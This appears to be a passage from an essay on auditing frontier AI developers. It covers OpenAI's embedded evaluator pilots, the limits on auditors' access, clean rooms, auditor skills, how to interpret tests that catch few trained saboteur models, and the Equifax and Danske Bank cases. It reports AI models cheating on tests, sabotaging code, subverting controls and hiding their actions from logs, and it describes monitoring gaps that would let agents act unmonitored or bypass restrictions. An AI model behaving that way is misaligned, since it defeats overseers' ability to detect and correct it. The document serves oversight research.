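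More access can come with limits on what auditors may publish. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of the model, one of them described as "railfree". Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. The post still reported that METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. This suggests that the approval process doesn't remove everything that might embarrass OpenAI, though readers can't know what, if anything, it removed.

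### Two researchers inside OpenAI

A 2026 pilot let outsiders see much more of how OpenAI's safeguards worked. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitored its AI agents. The pilot was separate from the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which had not examined whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

According to CNA, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. METR and Redwood called this "a deep level of access".

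The researchers found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. Someone who had only read OpenAI's monitoring policy would probably not have found either. The pilot is therefore good evidence that technical access can change an auditor's conclusion, even in a three-week audit by two people.

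OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more transparent. It's reasonable to keep the details of an unrepaired weakness secret, but it's harder to see why readers shouldn't know that something was redacted.

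OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The statement didn't cover any weaknesses that affected other systems. The evaluators had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The summary reliably described what had been wrong in July, but by October it was a poor guide to how well the monitoring worked.

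### What OpenAI agreed to in November

In September, Sam Altman pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, each with a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records |
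| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring may have missed | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety case documents |
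| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research has the most detailed task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. They will test whether training rewards subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use of the models, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three questions.

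METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. They intend it to be broader than the summer's pilot but haven't settled its scope.

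Transluce comes closest to auditing a safety team's work, because it will examine the team's own tests as well as the models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the assessment, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

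Goodfire's work is hardly auditing. The company studies what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. Helping to debug a training run is closer to first-line work in the Three Lines Model than to checking someone else's work, and Goodfire would be poorly placed to give an independent opinion on that run later. The work could still be very useful to OpenAI.

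### Whom the assessors may talk to, and what they may publish

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has also promised Transluce access to researchers who can provide context, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves these people in advance too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the four assessors can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages.

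An assessor who can't see the messages misses a good deal of information about how staff work. A written procedure might require staff to investigate every alert, while in a chat they might agree to ignore a certain type because most of those alerts are false. An assessor who reads only the procedure and the finished records may never learn about the agreement. An employee could mention it, but OpenAI has chosen which employees Apollo hears from, and someone with a complaint would have to accept that OpenAI might find out about the conversation before it really started.

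Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that part of the monitoring failed for a weekend. To report this, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it or find the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report the failure on the engineer's word alone.

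There is a reasonable case for this rule, because outsiders misunderstand things, as METR's investigators did when they mistook an agent's name for a project phase, and employees can be wrong about work outside their own team. But attestation is a fair check only if the assessor can look for the evidence independently. OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the weekend fell outside the agreed period, Apollo might be unable to establish what happened. OpenAI has at least agreed not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable.

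Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can then say whether the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report, including those results, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to the same committee. For internal models, Transluce will therefore be able to warn the board but not the public, much like an internal auditor.

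### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted "to quietly walk back". Von Arx told NPR that assessors need to talk to staff because staff help them find their blind spots.

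thezvi makes a more important criticism for anyone hoping that the agreements will work as an audit. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of embedded evaluators when Dario Amodei proposed them. OpenAI's assessors will mostly study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests detect bad behaviour. They could do that work perfectly and never learn that someone had released a model before the safety team finished a required test.

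OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which doesn't mention employee-like access.

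OpenAI's reply is a good reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't reconcile the pilots with the pledge. Apollo Research's September essay, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), had argued that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access". It pointed out that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo still accepted OpenAI's narrower terms, as an ambitious first step toward broader access. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

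In October, METR had offered a more exact standard than "employee-like". Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Apollo's access to training data and saved versions of models may come fairly close to what a safety researcher at OpenAI uses. But Apollo has less access to people, since an OpenAI researcher could message whoever had run the experiment about a strange result.

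### How to share secrets safely

The companies' main objection to wider access is that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, as CNA notes. Other industries have had to show valuable secrets to outsiders, and Gomez and colleagues describe several methods that AI companies could borrow.

In a clean room, the auditor works on a computer that can reach only approved material. The company disables copying, external drives and screenshots, and logs everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive material, the auditor might have to work in a guarded room at the company's headquarters, like the rooms governments use for classified documents. The summer pilot used a simpler version, with escorts and devices that stayed in the building.

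Tiered access gives each auditor only what their task requires. Someone who checks how the board approves releases can read policies and minutes on the company's ordinary systems. Only technical specialists would use the clean room, where they might examine red-teaming logs, the results of dangerous capability tests and, only if the audit needed them, the weights. This reduces the number of people who could leak the most sensitive information. But no single auditor sees everything, so the team has to compare notes carefully or it could miss a problem that shows up only when someone reads the minutes alongside the logs.

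Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to run a test without showing the company the questions. In one trial with a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute. Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and thought the guarantee would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The technique suits questions that an evaluator can write in advance, but it can't replace an interview or help someone explore unfamiliar logs.

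None of these methods can stop an auditor from remembering what they have read. An evaluator could learn how a company trains its models and join a competitor the next month without taking any files. This risk is greatest for ideas that fit in a few sentences and very small for model weights, which nobody can memorise. Contracts that delay such moves can help, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts of interest.

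These methods control what information leaves the company, which weakens the case for restricting what an auditor may see inside it. For example, a company has sound reasons not to give outsiders unrestricted access to its Slack messages, which contain legal advice, personal matters and product plans. But it could let an auditor search the safety and engineering channels in a clean room, with a lawyer removing privileged messages and recording how many they removed. This would take staff time, but the auditor could read most of the relevant messages without anyone being able to take them away.

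### Whether internal auditors would see more

Those who prefer internal auditors can argue that much of this effort is unnecessary. An internal auditor doesn't take data outside the company or publish anything, so there are no redactions to negotiate. A board could let its auditors read the messages, interview any employee and examine any training run, which is much more access than OpenAI has agreed to give its four assessors.

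But the right to see everything is only an expectation in the IIA's standards until the board enforces it. A manager at an AI company could keep auditors out of a high-risk area without forbidding the audit, by saying that the logs were too sensitive for anyone outside the engineering team. The audit committee might lack the technical knowledge to disagree.

Sometimes the manager would be right. A company that takes security seriously restricts what its own employees can see, because insiders can steal secrets too. An internal auditor who had read everything could join a competitor just as an evaluator could, and would know more. Tiered access and clean rooms therefore make sense for internal auditors too, and Gomez and colleagues proposed them with internal audit in mind.

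It's also unclear whether internal auditors see more in practice. The leading AI companies have published very little about what their internal auditors can access, whereas OpenAI's assessors have described some of the limits on their own access in detail. An audit department that concentrates on finance and governance might never open the monitoring code that METR and Redwood's researchers examined in July. If so, those researchers would have seen more of it in three weeks than the company's own auditors had.

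If a company won't let outsiders search its most sensitive logs, its internal auditors could do some of the searching for them. Suppose an outside auditor wants to know how many agent sessions at Tarnfield ran without monitoring in September. She writes the search, and an internal auditor runs it on the full logs and reports 40 such sessions out of 20,000. She picks 100 sessions at random from the 19,960 that were supposedly monitored and reads those records herself in the clean room. If all 100 were monitored, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the rest were unmonitored. If any of the 100 was unmonitored, the reported count is wrong, and Tarnfield would have to let her see more of the logs or accept a weaker opinion.

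## What auditors must know

The auditor who searched Tarnfield's logs for unmonitored sessions knew how to write the search herself. Otherwise, she would have had to ask the monitoring team to write it, relying on the people under audit to find their own gaps.

To check a safety team's work, auditors need to know how companies train, test and secure AI systems, how to gather and weigh evidence, and what the law and the company's own promises require. Few people know all of this well.

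### Who usually knows what

| | Usually knows | Usually lacks | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | How to sample records, trace a decision and test a control | An understanding of how models can distort test results | Accepts a well-documented test that measures the wrong thing |
| Safety researcher | How models behave and why tests fail | Practice in checking whether records are complete | Trusts a colleague's figures because the method looks sound |
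| Regulator | What the law requires and how to obtain documents | Up-to-date technical knowledge | Treats a complete file as proof of a safe system |

People in the field report that technical expertise and auditing skill tend not to go together, though this is a generalisation. Gomez and colleagues think AI companies have deep technical expertise but may have to learn how to run an internal audit. Outside audit providers tend to know how to audit but lack the technical expertise. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

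Some audit habits are useful in an AI company but need technical knowledge to apply. A financial auditor will ask whether a manager could have altered a record, and in an AI company should also ask whether a model could have. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and said companies should treat the tools that record these systems' actions as critical to security. An accountant might think to ask whether an agent could edit its own log, but would probably need an engineer to find out.

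Auditors also have to protect what they collect. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public AI models. Attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

### How to judge a safety team's work

An auditor should start by finding out which danger the work addresses, because a label such as "biosecurity" can cover several. Testing whether a model can explain a published laboratory method helps assess the danger from a novice who doesn't know the method, but shows much less about the danger from an expert who wants help designing something new. If Tarnfield promises in its safety framework to guard against both, the auditor should report that the team has tested for only one, even if the test is good.

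The auditor then needs to know what result would count against the team's claim. If Tarnfield says its models are "increasingly well aligned", it's hard to think of a result that would prove the claim wrong. The claims that Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI are more exact. One, as thezvi quotes it, is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would refute that claim.

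Apollo also claims that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. This is harder to test, because reasoning that escaped detection won't appear in OpenAI's list of detected cases. An assessor could instead train a model to subvert its controls and see whether the monitoring detects its reasoning.

The auditor must also understand how the team's tests can mislead. METR's best-known measure, for example, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could barely put an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

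Suppose a company had promised extra security for any model that reached 24 hours. An auditor who saw only the 12-hour figure would think the model was well short of the threshold, though it might have been far past it.

The same measure could also make models look too capable. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that software scores every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that they weren't representative. An auditor would have to decide which of these faults matter for the claim under audit. If a company says its model is too weak to be dangerous, the missing upper limit is probably the most serious fault. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are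 getting harder to measure.

### When a test finds nothing

When a test finds no sign of danger, the model may be safe or the test may be weak. To tell which, an auditor needs to know how often the test would detect a dangerous model.

Suppose Tarnfield's safety team tests whether a new model sabotages the code it writes, and finds nothing. The auditor asks staff to train several versions of the model to sabotage code secretly, then runs the same test on them. It catches 30% of them. If the auditor had thought there was a 20% chance that the new model was a saboteur, the clean result should lower that only a little:

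(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If the test had caught 95% of the saboteurs, the chance would have fallen to about 1%. The safety team's report could look the same in both cases, unless the team had measured how often its test works.

The 20% is a guess, and another auditor might start with 5% or 50%. The calculation also assumes that the test never flags a model that isn't a saboteur, and that a real saboteur would be no harder to catch than the ones staff trained. The second assumption may well be too optimistic. Even so, an auditor who learns that a test misses 70% of known saboteurs has a good reason to tell the board not to rely on it.

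### From a legal duty to a finding

Part of regulatory expertise is turning a general duty into something an auditor can check. An example is Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers how a company assesses its own processes for managing systemic risks.

Suppose Tarnfield has signed the Code, and an auditor wants to know whether it met this duty before its June release.

| Step | What the auditor writes |
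|---|---|
| Duty | The company must make someone responsible for assessing its risk processes, and the results must reach the board |
| Criterion | Before the June release, a named person had assessed each process, and the board had received every serious weakness they found |
| Test | Check that a dated document names someone for each process, then trace each serious weakness from the assessment to the board papers |
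| Evidence to request | The document that assigns responsibility, the full assessments and test logs, all drafts of the board's summary, the minutes, and interviews with the assessor and two directors |
| Finding | The board didn't learn before the release that the monitoring software had missed 18 of 60 staged attacks |

The criterion is more exact than the duty. "Before the June release" and "every serious weakness" are the auditor's interpretation of the duty, and the report should say this so that Tarnfield or a regulator can disagree.

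In this example, Tarnfield had made its head of risk responsible for all the assessments. She wrote that the monitoring software had "a recall of 0.70 on the staged set", which means it caught 42 of the 60 attacks. The manager who ran the software then wrote the board's summary, reporting that the risk team had assessed the monitoring and that improvements were under way. This was true, but the summary left out the recall, which was the one number the directors needed.

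A lawyer working alone would find the document that named the head of risk, a dated assessment, and minutes showing that the board had received a summary. She could easily conclude that Tarnfield had complied. Even if she read the full assessment, she might not realise that a recall of 0.70 meant 18 missed attacks, or know whether that was unusually bad.

An engineer working alone would notice the number at once and probably write a report about how to improve the software. But this commitment is to assess risk processes and report the results, so weak monitoring doesn't by itself breach it, and fixing the software wouldn't make up for the failure to tell the board. If the team had repaired the software by the time of the audit, the engineer might close the matter, even though the directors had let the June release go ahead without knowing about the problem.

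### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Company promises can be harder to interpret than laws. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point at which help from AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. Before then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to check.

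METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

Getting this far took technical knowledge, because METR had to rule out greater computing power as the cause. METR also had scores for three internal models that were better than any public model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

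Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold also depends on how one interprets the threshold. At twice the old pace, the company makes one extra year of progress each year. If AI is responsible for 80% of that extra year, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 years of progress per year, slightly short of the threshold. If progress from any cause counts, Anthropic has reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed it already.

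An auditor couldn't give reasonable assurance that the threshold had or hadn't been crossed, because the range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of it. But the auditor could say that by October there was no longer good evidence that the threshold was some way off. Readers would have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the 80%.

thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. This is a good reason to gather evidence even when experts think they know the answer.

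### How few people can do this work

METR is one of the best-known independent evaluators, but it is small. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it had around 35 employees in 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said a lack of talent, rather than money, was holding METR back.

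Six METR researchers now have employee-level access at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If METR sent six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36 people, about its entire staff, including office staff.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about an audit of the whole company, but six people could still audit a few of its promises well, as long as their report made clear how little of the company they had examined.

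Public bodies recruit from the same small group of people. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded public body that tests the most capable models. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026.

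Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At METR's top advertised salary, the whole budget would pay for about 20 people. A bill in Congress would double it, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year.

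CAISI has done a lot with this money. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and can draw on experts from other agencies (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic have credited AISI, but not CAISI, with finding weaknesses in several recent models. Secrecy may explain some of the difference in credit, since in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

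CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Such frequent turnover will make it harder for the agency to plan audits that last several years.

The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, pays METR to advise it on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. AISI has also funded METR. These arrangements spread scarce knowledge, but they may also lead an evaluator, a regulator and a government institute to miss the same problems.

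### Mixed teams and borrowed researchers

The quickest remedy is to put people with different skills on one team. In the Tarnfield example, the engineer would have explained the 0.70 and the lawyer why the board should have seen it. But they would have to examine the same evidence together. If Tarnfield had commissioned separate legal and technical reviews, the lawyer could have approved the paperwork and the engineer the repaired software, and nobody would have reported the breach.

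A company could also lend safety researchers to its audit unit for a year. The IIA's 12-month cooling-off rule would stop them from auditing their own recent work for that whole year, but they could audit a different subject. A researcher who built Tarnfield's bioweapons tests could audit its cyberattack tests straight away, since she knows how such tests fail and has no stake in that set.

A harder problem is that a safety researcher lent to an audit returns to her team afterward. If the manager of the tests she audits also runs the tests she works on, she will soon need that manager's goodwill and may soften her report. The company could lend her only to audits of teams under a different manager, or hire outside researchers who don't expect to work on the safety team afterward.

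The US government is considering a similar idea. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He proposed that they come to CAISI for "tours of duty". These tours would bring in current knowledge, but an evaluator who plans to return to an AI company has a reason not to upset it.

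### Accreditation

Desai points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of assessors' work. Her point about the Accord is correct, though Schellman would probably gain from such rules because it already provides accredited assurance and some of its competitors may not.

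Accreditation would be a good way to exclude firms that ignore basic audit practice, for example by assessing a control they helped design. It would be less useful for finding people who can judge a new kind of test. An exam based on this year's methods might be out of date by the time most candidates had passed it, and a costly process could shut out small groups of researchers who know more than the large firms.

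The accounting profession has become more confident about certificates for AI. In 2024, Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* quoted EY's technology chief on AI audits as a certifying mark: "I don't know technically how we would do that." By November 2026, the American accountants' association AICPA and the certification body AIUC had announced a joint service that combines a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. The quarterly tests are an improvement on a yearly certificate, but being able to test a customer-service agent doesn't necessarily qualify a firm to judge whether a bioweapons test works.

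### AI tools that help auditors

AI could make up for some of the shortage by reading more records than people can. METR relied on AI agents for much of its Hugging Face inquiry. But Gomez and colleagues say that continuous automated auditing needs specialist expertise, strong data security and oversight of the audit system. The tools therefore also add work for the people who understand them.

Suppose an AI tool reads 100,000 records of what Tarnfield's agents did and flags 300 as suspicious. The auditor reads all 300, which shows how many were false alarms but not what the tool missed. She therefore also reads a random 300 of the 99,700 records it passed, and finds nothing wrong. She can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the passed records contain a problem, which means the tool could still have missed nearly 1,000 bad records.

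For rare misbehaviour, the auditor would learn more by planting 50 fake cases among the records and counting how many the tool flags. She should write them without help from the AI behind the tool, since it might produce only the kinds of misbehaviour it can recognise. She could also run a second tool built on another company's model and read the records on which the two disagree. Tarnfield's own model might miss the same things as the agents it was checking, or even hide their misbehaviour.

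### What to do when nobody has the skill

Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors may take on only work for which they have or can acquire the necessary competence. The IAASB's assurance standard lets an auditor use an expert, but the lead auditor must be involved enough in the expert's work to take responsibility for the conclusion. An auditor therefore can't sign an opinion based on a virologist's report without understanding how the virologist reached the report's conclusions.

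Suppose Tarnfield's audit committee asks whether the company's bioweapons test works, and nobody in the audit unit knows any virology. The chief audit executive could hire a specialist, or postpone the audit until one is available. If neither is possible before the next release, her team could still check whether staff ran the test as written. She should then tell the committee in writing that nobody has checked whether the test works, so that the directors don't mistake this audit for the one they asked for.

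## What happens after an auditor finds a fault

After a chief audit executive puts a warning in writing, someone else has to act on it. Internal auditors at the credit-reporting firm Equifax and at Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, found serious faults long before the public heard of them. At both companies, the faults persisted for more than a year after the audits.

### Equifax's unpatched software

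In 2017, attackers got into Equifax's systems and exposed the personal information of 148 million Americans. Two years earlier, the company's internal auditors had examined how it installed patches, the software updates that close known security holes. They found "a number of significant deficiencies", according to a congressional report quoted in Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). A Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the auditors had counted more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities with overdue patches, and that Equifax never did a follow-up audit.

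The attackers used this kind of weakness. On 7 March 2017, a critical vulnerability became public in Apache Struts, a free software package that Equifax used. Two days later, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people. The team told anyone "responsible for an Apache Struts installation" to patch it within 48 hours, according to the FTC (2019), the US consumer protection agency. Nobody patched the company's online dispute portal, and the attackers came in through it. The Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee (2018) called the breach "entirely preventable".

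The email failed because Equifax hadn't settled who was responsible for what. Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018) explains that patching ran "on the honor system" and relied on employees to identify themselves as the owners of particular systems. The company had no complete list of its systems and had refused several requests to fund one. Its head of security wrote the rules but had no authority over the IT staff who were supposed to follow them.

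Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that the breach happened largely because one employee hadn't forwarded an email. That may be true, but a process that depends on one forwarded email is faulty, and Equifax's auditors had reported faults in that process in 2015. They might have achieved more if a manager with authority over the IT staff had been responsible for the repairs and the auditors had come back to check. Those measures weren't enough at Danske Bank, where auditors named people responsible for repairs and came back.

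### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank's branch in Estonia had several thousand customers from outside the country, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. About €200 billion flowed through their accounts from 2007 to 2015. The bank hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate, and the firm's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) concludes that a large part of the payments were probably suspicious.

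The bank's internal auditors made the problem harder to see. Their reports on the branch from 2011 to 2013 were generally positive. When Denmark's financial regulator, the FSA, asked about these customers in 2012, managers cited internal audit's assessment.

On 27 December 2013, an employee at the branch emailed internal audit, a member of the Executive Board (the bank's top managers) and two others. The employee wrote that the branch had knowingly kept dealing with a company that filed false accounts, and that a colleague had helped the company replace them with new false ones.

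This time the bank used auditors from outside the branch. Within three weeks they had confirmed some of the allegations. In February, three of them visited Estonia, where an employee told them that the branch didn't identify the real owners of some customers because doing so could cause problems for those customers if the Russian authorities asked. On 5 February, the auditors told senior managers that they couldn't identify the owners or the source of the money, and recommended a full independent review of all the non-resident customers. The chief executive suggested considering whether to stop new business immediately and wind down the rest in a controlled way.

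Up to this point, the audit had worked very well. Two days later, a working group of executives, managers and auditors agreed on six actions.

| Action agreed on 7 February 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Take no new offshore customers | Within five days, the group allowed exceptions |
| End all business with intermediaries, who moved money for clients unknown to the bank | Bond trading stopped, but some intermediaries kept making payments |
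| Get an outside opinion on the controls | A consultancy found 17 deficiencies, all "critical or significant" |
| Review the files the auditors had identified | The branch reviewed its own corporate customers, and did it badly |
| Consider action against staff | The group discussed this but took no action |
| Decide who should tell regulators | An email mentions an informal call, but Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence of a report |

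In March, the auditors gave the branch the worst of their three ratings and made six urgent recommendations, each with a deadline and a person responsible for it. But the people responsible all worked at the branch, and these customers produced about 90% of the bank's pre-tax profit in Estonia.

In July, the auditors checked eight customers the branch had already reviewed and approved. They criticised the review, then raised the possibility of a later deadline, which the branch accepted. The auditors told the audit committee that the handling of new customers had improved and that the review of existing ones needed "more focus".

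Nobody properly investigated whether staff had colluded with customers. The bank's lawyers hired a consultancy to look into misconduct, but two members of the Executive Board overturned the decision. The compliance department took over, with a list of allegations that left out collusion. In July, the business side told internal audit that the bank had investigated everything the whistleblower had alleged. Internal audit repeated the claim in its October report and agreed with it.

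The branch closed most of the accounts in late 2015. By then, the last bank that handled its dollar payments had stopped serving it, and the Estonian regulator had issued a highly critical report. The auditors had enough evidence in February 2014, but they left the fixes to people who would lose a profitable business by making them, and later accepted those people's reports on their own progress.

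### Powers an auditor could have

Most internal auditors can't order repairs. Under the IIA's standards, a chief audit executive who thinks managers have accepted too much risk must take the matter to the board, but isn't responsible for resolving it. An auditor who chose how to repair a company's monitoring software would later have to audit their own decision. Managers might also stop worrying about a danger if they thought the auditors were handling it. A company can still give its auditors more power than the right to make recommendations.

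The easiest power to grant auditors is a private meeting with the board. The IIA favours such meetings, and the board committee in the White House Accord could easily provide them. Executives may confide less in auditors who meet directors without them. A meeting also achieves little if the directors don't ask about repairs. According to an audit report that Danske's board received in April 2014, managers had agreed to a series of actions and would complete them that year. In a private meeting, a director could have asked the auditors which of those actions they had checked.

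Auditors could also set a deadline and test again when it passes. Gomez and colleagues want managers to answer each finding by a set date. A second test takes up auditors' and engineers' time. At Tarnfield, the invented company whose monitoring missed 18 of 60 staged attacks, the auditors would need to stage new attacks, because staff could have tuned the software to catch the old ones. At Danske, the second test showed that the review of customers was poor, but the deadline was then extended. For the most serious faults, only the audit committee should be able to grant more time, and it should have to record why.

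Brundage, Homewood and their colleagues want outside auditors to publish at least a summary of their findings. Publication lets customers and competitors put pressure on a company that is slow to fix faults, but it can also help attackers, and staff may be less frank if they expect to read their words in the news. Internal auditors work for the board, so they rarely publish their findings. A company could instead publish how many serious faults were still unfixed after their deadline, and whether auditors had confirmed the repairs. The summary of last summer's monitoring pilot at OpenAI gave readers only the company's word that it had patched its production safeguards.

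Apollo Research argues that auditors' recommendations need the backing of a regulator. It also warns that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down. A right to tell a regulator would help only if auditors used it. In January 2014, Danske's auditors wrote that they had found nothing that needed immediate reporting, and a month later the working group was still discussing whose job it was to report. A duty with a clear trigger, such as a serious fault still open 60 days after its deadline, would leave less to discuss. But managers may then argue harder over whether a fault counts as serious, and the regulator would need staff who can understand the reports.

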